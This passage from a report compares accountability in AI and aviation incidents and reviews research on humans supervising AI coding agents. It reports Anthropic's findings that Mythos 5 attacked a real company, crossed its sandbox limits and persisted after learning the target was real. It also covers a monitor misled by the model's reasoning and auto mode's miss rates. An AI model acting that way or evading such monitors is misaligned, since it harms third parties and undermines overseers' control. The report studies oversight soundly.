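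It did find a decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the version without them more usable, and it did only slightly worse in the evaluations of the time, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers omitting the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with MCAS, people had approved the decisions behind the weakness.

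Learned behaviour is also less repeatable. If engineers repeatedly feed MCAS the same false reading, they should get the same command each time. In July Anthropic took some comfort that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real company. But when researchers later reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original run had been lucky. An AI incident is therefore closer to a single draw from a range of possible behaviours, and an investigator needs many replays to learn what the model tends to do.

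The July account fits the aviation pattern of a machine acting on a false input, with the sentence about internet access corresponding to the broken altimeter. However, the autothrottle at Schiphol took its height from one altimeter and had no way to check it, whereas Mythos 5 had plenty of other evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

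### Conduct or deployment?

The case for blaming the model's conduct rests on experiments that put different models in the same situation. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. A misconfigured environment cannot explain these differences, because all four models faced the same kind of scenario. The problem also appeared in ordinary programming tasks, where Mythos 5 tried to cross the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

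Another experiment weakens the defence that Mythos 5 was merely mistaken about whether its target was real. Researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with clearer evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route.

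The case for blaming the deployment changes the surroundings and keeps the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reran it with different information:

| Information added | Reruns with any action against the real company |
|---|---|
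| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped the attack. Other models also responded to better instructions. When a permitted way to end the task was available soon after its target went offline, the internal research model gave up in every rerun. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working, so it is hard to call the incident a failure of the model alone.

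Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that the screening software on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. An organisation can put such protections in place without knowing why a model misbehaves. A deployment that relies on perfect conduct is poorly designed if every model sometimes misbehaves.

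But a safeguard can make the same error as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors reviewed the Mythos 5 incident afterwards and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated everything as simulated on the basis of the model's written reasoning. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Someone who counted the monitor as an independent safeguard would have overestimated the safety of the whole system, as Boeing did when it relied on its pilots.

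Both cases are sound as far as they go, since better conduct or a better deployment could each have prevented much of the harm. To see how much each contributes, researchers need to vary both. Suppose two models attempt the same task with vague and with clear instructions, and these are the shares of runs that end in harm:

| | Vague instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% |
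| Model B | 30% | 3% |

A company that starts with model A and vague instructions removes 50 points of harm by changing the model, and another 27 by then clarifying the instructions. If it clarifies the instructions first, that removes 70 points, and changing the model removes only 7 more. Any percentage split of the blame would depend on the order of the changes, so it is more useful to report the harm for all four combinations of model and instructions.

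Anthropic's experiments come close to this design but have weaknesses. Many replays began in the middle of a run, after the model had already taken harmful steps, and a model tends to continue what it has started. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In the simulated scenarios, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the situation as at least partly fake, which it was. The program that ran the scenarios was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the 82% figure is not an estimate of how Mythos 5 would act for a customer.

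Better evidence would come from complete runs, from the first prompt onwards, in environments that the models cannot distinguish from real ones. Investigators of an incident would need the exact model version, the prompt, the permissions and a record of which safeguards were on. They should also be independent, because a developer has a commercial interest in blaming the environment and a supplier may have one in blaming the model. Anthropic also cites the difficulty of testing alignment to support its campaign to slow AI development. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the transcripts and interview its staff.

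## Human supervision of AI agents

Anyone who gives an AI agent a job becomes its supervisor. Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code read files, edit code and run commands on a user's computer.

### What the supervisor does

The work resembles the tasks that Sheridan and Hennessy listed in 1984. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page. The developer has to:

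- set the task, for example by saying that the page should load within two seconds and look the same as before;
- grant permissions, perhaps letting the agent edit the project's files but not open the customer database;
- approve steps, such as a request to install new software;
- read the log of what the agent has changed and tested;
- interrupt if the agent starts rewriting the login system;
- review the result before customers use it.

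Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model classified the decisions in the transcripts by who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

Each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had about four prompts. Reading all the output from a typical session at 250 words a minute would take nearly 40 minutes, so most supervisors have to choose what to look at.

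### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code originally required users' approval by default before running a command or changing a file, which made them what Baum and Laux call a gate. Users who turned this requirement off became a switch, since they could then only interrupt the agent.

As people gain experience with AI agents, they tend to shift from approving each action in advance to interrupting the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping.

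Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the interruption rates are hard to compare. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, without interrupting. People who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up. And the rates do not show whether users interrupted the turns that needed it.

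People can intervene less often even as an agent's performance improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But among outside customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones.

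Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove that users are careless, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. To judge how well users supervise, a researcher needs to know which requests were dangerous.

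Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester did a coding task in a practice environment, and at some point the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a separate model checks risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. The published totals imply these results:

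| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

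The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its customers can do without permission requests. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans.

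### When output outruns review

Programmers usually have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes. They submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before anyone adds it to the shared code. Reviewers now have much more code to read.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, but review changed a great deal:

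| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Of these, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

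He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss undiscovered faults and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and chose to let automated review approve some changes late in the period. Its figures show what can happen when output grows faster than review, but other companies might protect human review or slow down.

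Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. They asked those who had worked before AI-assisted coding what had changed:

| Problem for the reviewer | More than before | Less than before |
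|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews was difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows an improvement, perhaps because AI readily writes descriptions. A description may not help much if the author cannot answer questions about the code. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

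Most respondents who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, which would explain the difference even if AI helps. The survey relied on respondents' memory, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers.

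### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can operate. For AI agents it would be:

agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to check it and get it going again. If each agent can work for 12 minutes and each interaction takes 3, the person can attend to four other agents while the first one works, so one person can supervise five agents in total (12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5).

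Waiting reduces the number of agents a person can supervise. If each interaction also includes 3 minutes of waiting, perhaps for a test to finish before the person can reply, it takes 6 minutes in all, and the person can supervise only 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3 agents.

Both answers are upper limits because they leave the supervisor no spare time. With five agents, five 3-minute interactions fill each 15-minute cycle, so one difficult problem would keep the other four agents waiting. This is the kind of saturation Woods warned about.

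AI agents also break several of the formula's assumptions:

- Neglect time should be predictable. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Even these are not true neglect times, because a turn ends when the agent stops, not when it first needs help.
- The supervisor should be able to tell when an agent needs attention. A robot stuck against a wall visibly stops making progress, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work.
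- An agent waiting for attention should do no harm. A coding agent left alone for too long might delete files or publish private data.
- The agents should work independently. When two of them edit the same program, each change can be correct alone but break the other.
- Interaction time should not depend on how long the agent has been working. In practice, longer work usually leaves more to review.

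The last problem limits the benefit of more capable agents. Suppose an interaction takes 3 minutes plus half a minute for every minute of the agent's work. After 12 minutes of work, the interaction takes 9 minutes, and the formula gives 12 ÷ 9 + 1, or about 2.3 agents. If the agents can work for an hour, it gives 60 ÷ 33 + 1, or about 2.8. The number of agents stays below 3 however long they can work. To supervise more, the person would have to review faster or leave some of the work unread.

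### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so people have to oversee them while they work.
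2. Agents produce more information than people can follow and ask for many approvals. Users get tired and start approving by habit.
3. Heavy use of AI also weakens the knowledge and critical thinking that users need to notice mistakes.
4. Developers may then treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train new systems to win more of them.
5. Those systems could learn to give confident, simplified accounts that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

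The paper states a position and reports no new experiment. It supports the second step fairly well. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is also evidence for this step.

The third step is less well supported because most of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command. Fatigue also differs from loss of skill because a break may cure it. The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers make a loss of skill plausible, but their results were mixed.

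The training loop in the last two steps is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop. They cite evidence that users prefer models that agree with them too readily, which lends it some support. But nobody has shown that approvals from tired users made a deployed agent harder to oversee. Developers could avoid the problem by training on independent checks of the work as well as users' approvals.

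Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first difference is real, but the claim about speed is harder to assess because better agents may also make fewer mistakes.

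A direct test would follow two groups of programmers for several months, one supervising agents and the other doing similar work by hand. Before and after that period, researchers would measure how many planted mistakes each group caught when rested and when tired. If the supervisors got worse even when rested, the third step would have much stronger support.

### Conditions for effective oversight

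Philosophers and psychologists have tried to specify what an overseer needs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider jointly necessary and sufficient:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How supervision of an agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to prevent or reduce the harm | The agent sends an email before the user can stop it |
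| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the problem and respond | The log lists 300 commands but hides which ones touched customer data |
| Self-control | Control over their own conduct | The user is exhausted when the sixtieth request arrives |
| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | The user's bonus depends on how many changes they finish |

Causal power and epistemic access correspond closely to directability and observability, which Woods and Sarter wanted in the cockpit. The other two concern the person and their working conditions, so an organisation could have an excellent interface and still have poor oversight.

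Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and did not show which approach caught the most errors, but they suggest that asking overseers to check everything can undermine their motivation.

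In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) add that people should be able to trace who was responsible for a decision. They would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks, require human supervision for medium-risk tasks, and limit AI to assisting on high-risk ones.

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

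- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

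The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. A general coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires overseers to be prepared and able to intervene, not just to have a place in the process. It does not require a person to approve every action. On this reading, an employee who spends three seconds approving each rejection of a job application does not provide effective oversight, even though every rejection needs their approval. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether anyone can realistically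 do it. Article 14 acknowledges this problem by referring to automation bias, but people who are aware of a bias do not necessarily overcome it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Organisations can support overseers in several ways, although researchers have tested few of them on people supervising AI agents.

#### Fewer and better-placed approvals

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the gap does not show that people are better at spotting danger when they review plans. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. A better test would be to hide the same dangerous command among 5 requests for some people and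 50 for others.

#### Reversible actions

If a copy of a database is separate from the original, an agent working on the copy cannot destroy the original, even if its supervisor is not paying attention. This protection follows from the design, so it does not need to be shown by experiment.

Designers can also use reversibility to decide which actions should need approval. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would send its supervisor 8 requests per 1,000 actions. The estimate came from a model that had no information about what happened after each action, so the true figure may be higher. People also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and they cannot take back a secret that an agent has published.

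#### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's experiments support giving supervisors breaks, and the testers' declining refusal rate suggests that long sessions are also a problem when supervising agents. The benefit of rotating supervisors is less certain because a new supervisor has to learn what the agent has been doing. A handover may work well between tasks but badly in the middle of one.

#### Practice without AI

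Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work themselves. Bainbridge gave similar advice to plant operators, and it is reasonable given the research on skills. However, nobody seems to have shown how much practice a programmer needs, or that practice helps them catch an agent's mistakes. Practice also takes time away from reviewing, and time for reviewing is already short.

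#### Planted errors

An organisation can occasionally insert a known mistake into an agent's work and see whether the supervisor catches it. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can reveal a weakness that is not visible in approval rates. The method is better for assessing groups than individuals, because a person who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Supervisors may also learn what planted errors look like, or resent the surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues would give supervisors a break or retraining when they miss errors.

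#### Automated monitors

The evidence on automated monitors is the most direct, but much of it comes from the company that sells them. Auto mode's 89% detection rate was for clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test, the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

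Anthropic shows this monitor only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. This guards against the weakness in the Mythos 5 incident, where a monitor accepted the model's belief that everything was simulated. The monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it interrupts much less often than requesting approval for every step would. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person.

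Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have given the agents different work. Anthropic says that auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The testers' results suggest that such review may be rare, so an organisation that relies on it should measure how often it happens.

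The best-supported approach combines limits on what the agent can damage, a monitor that checks routine actions, and human approval only for a few consequential decisions. Breaks, practice and planted errors can help people make those decisions well.

### Setting limits in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving most of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She saves little time if she approves each reply, but if she only reviews general patterns once a week, she may discover too late that the agent has revealed a confidential result.

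They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand. She might forbid the agent to share unpublished results and tell it to ask her about any message from a journalist. The agent would then work alone within those limits. Afterwards she would inspect its log and reasons and improve the instructions.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where this can fail, which her confidentiality rule can illustrate:

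- Specification: she forgets to include the rule.
- Translation: the agent takes "unpublished" to exclude a draft that she has shared with a colleague.
- Compliance: the agent has the right rule but breaks it.
- Inspection: she does not notice the breach in the log.

On their account, she must answer for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions. She therefore owes an explanation, but it does not follow that she deserves punishment. An employer could easily confuse the two and blame her for software that failed to enforce her rules, making her a "moral crumple zone".

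Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that humans must not review code. At the other extreme, they note that guidelines from the Debian software project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

Baum and colleagues still allow for human intervention, since the agent must hand over to a person when the escalation conditions are met. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies also include limits set in advance. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the agent's work a person should follow as it happens.

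The case for limits is strong when people can identify the harm beforehand and software can enforce the rule. Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident support this, because an explicit prohibition stopped the attack every time. But Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and have not tested whether ordinary users can write adequate limits or inspect logs carefully. Under their proposal, a supervisor still needs expertise and attention, though at different times.

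Limits on an agent's actions also cannot prevent every bad result. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have almost always disrupted how users viewed their mail. Nobody realised this until the team had accepted the change. A rule against deleting data or using the internet would not have helped, because the agent was doing work it was allowed to do.
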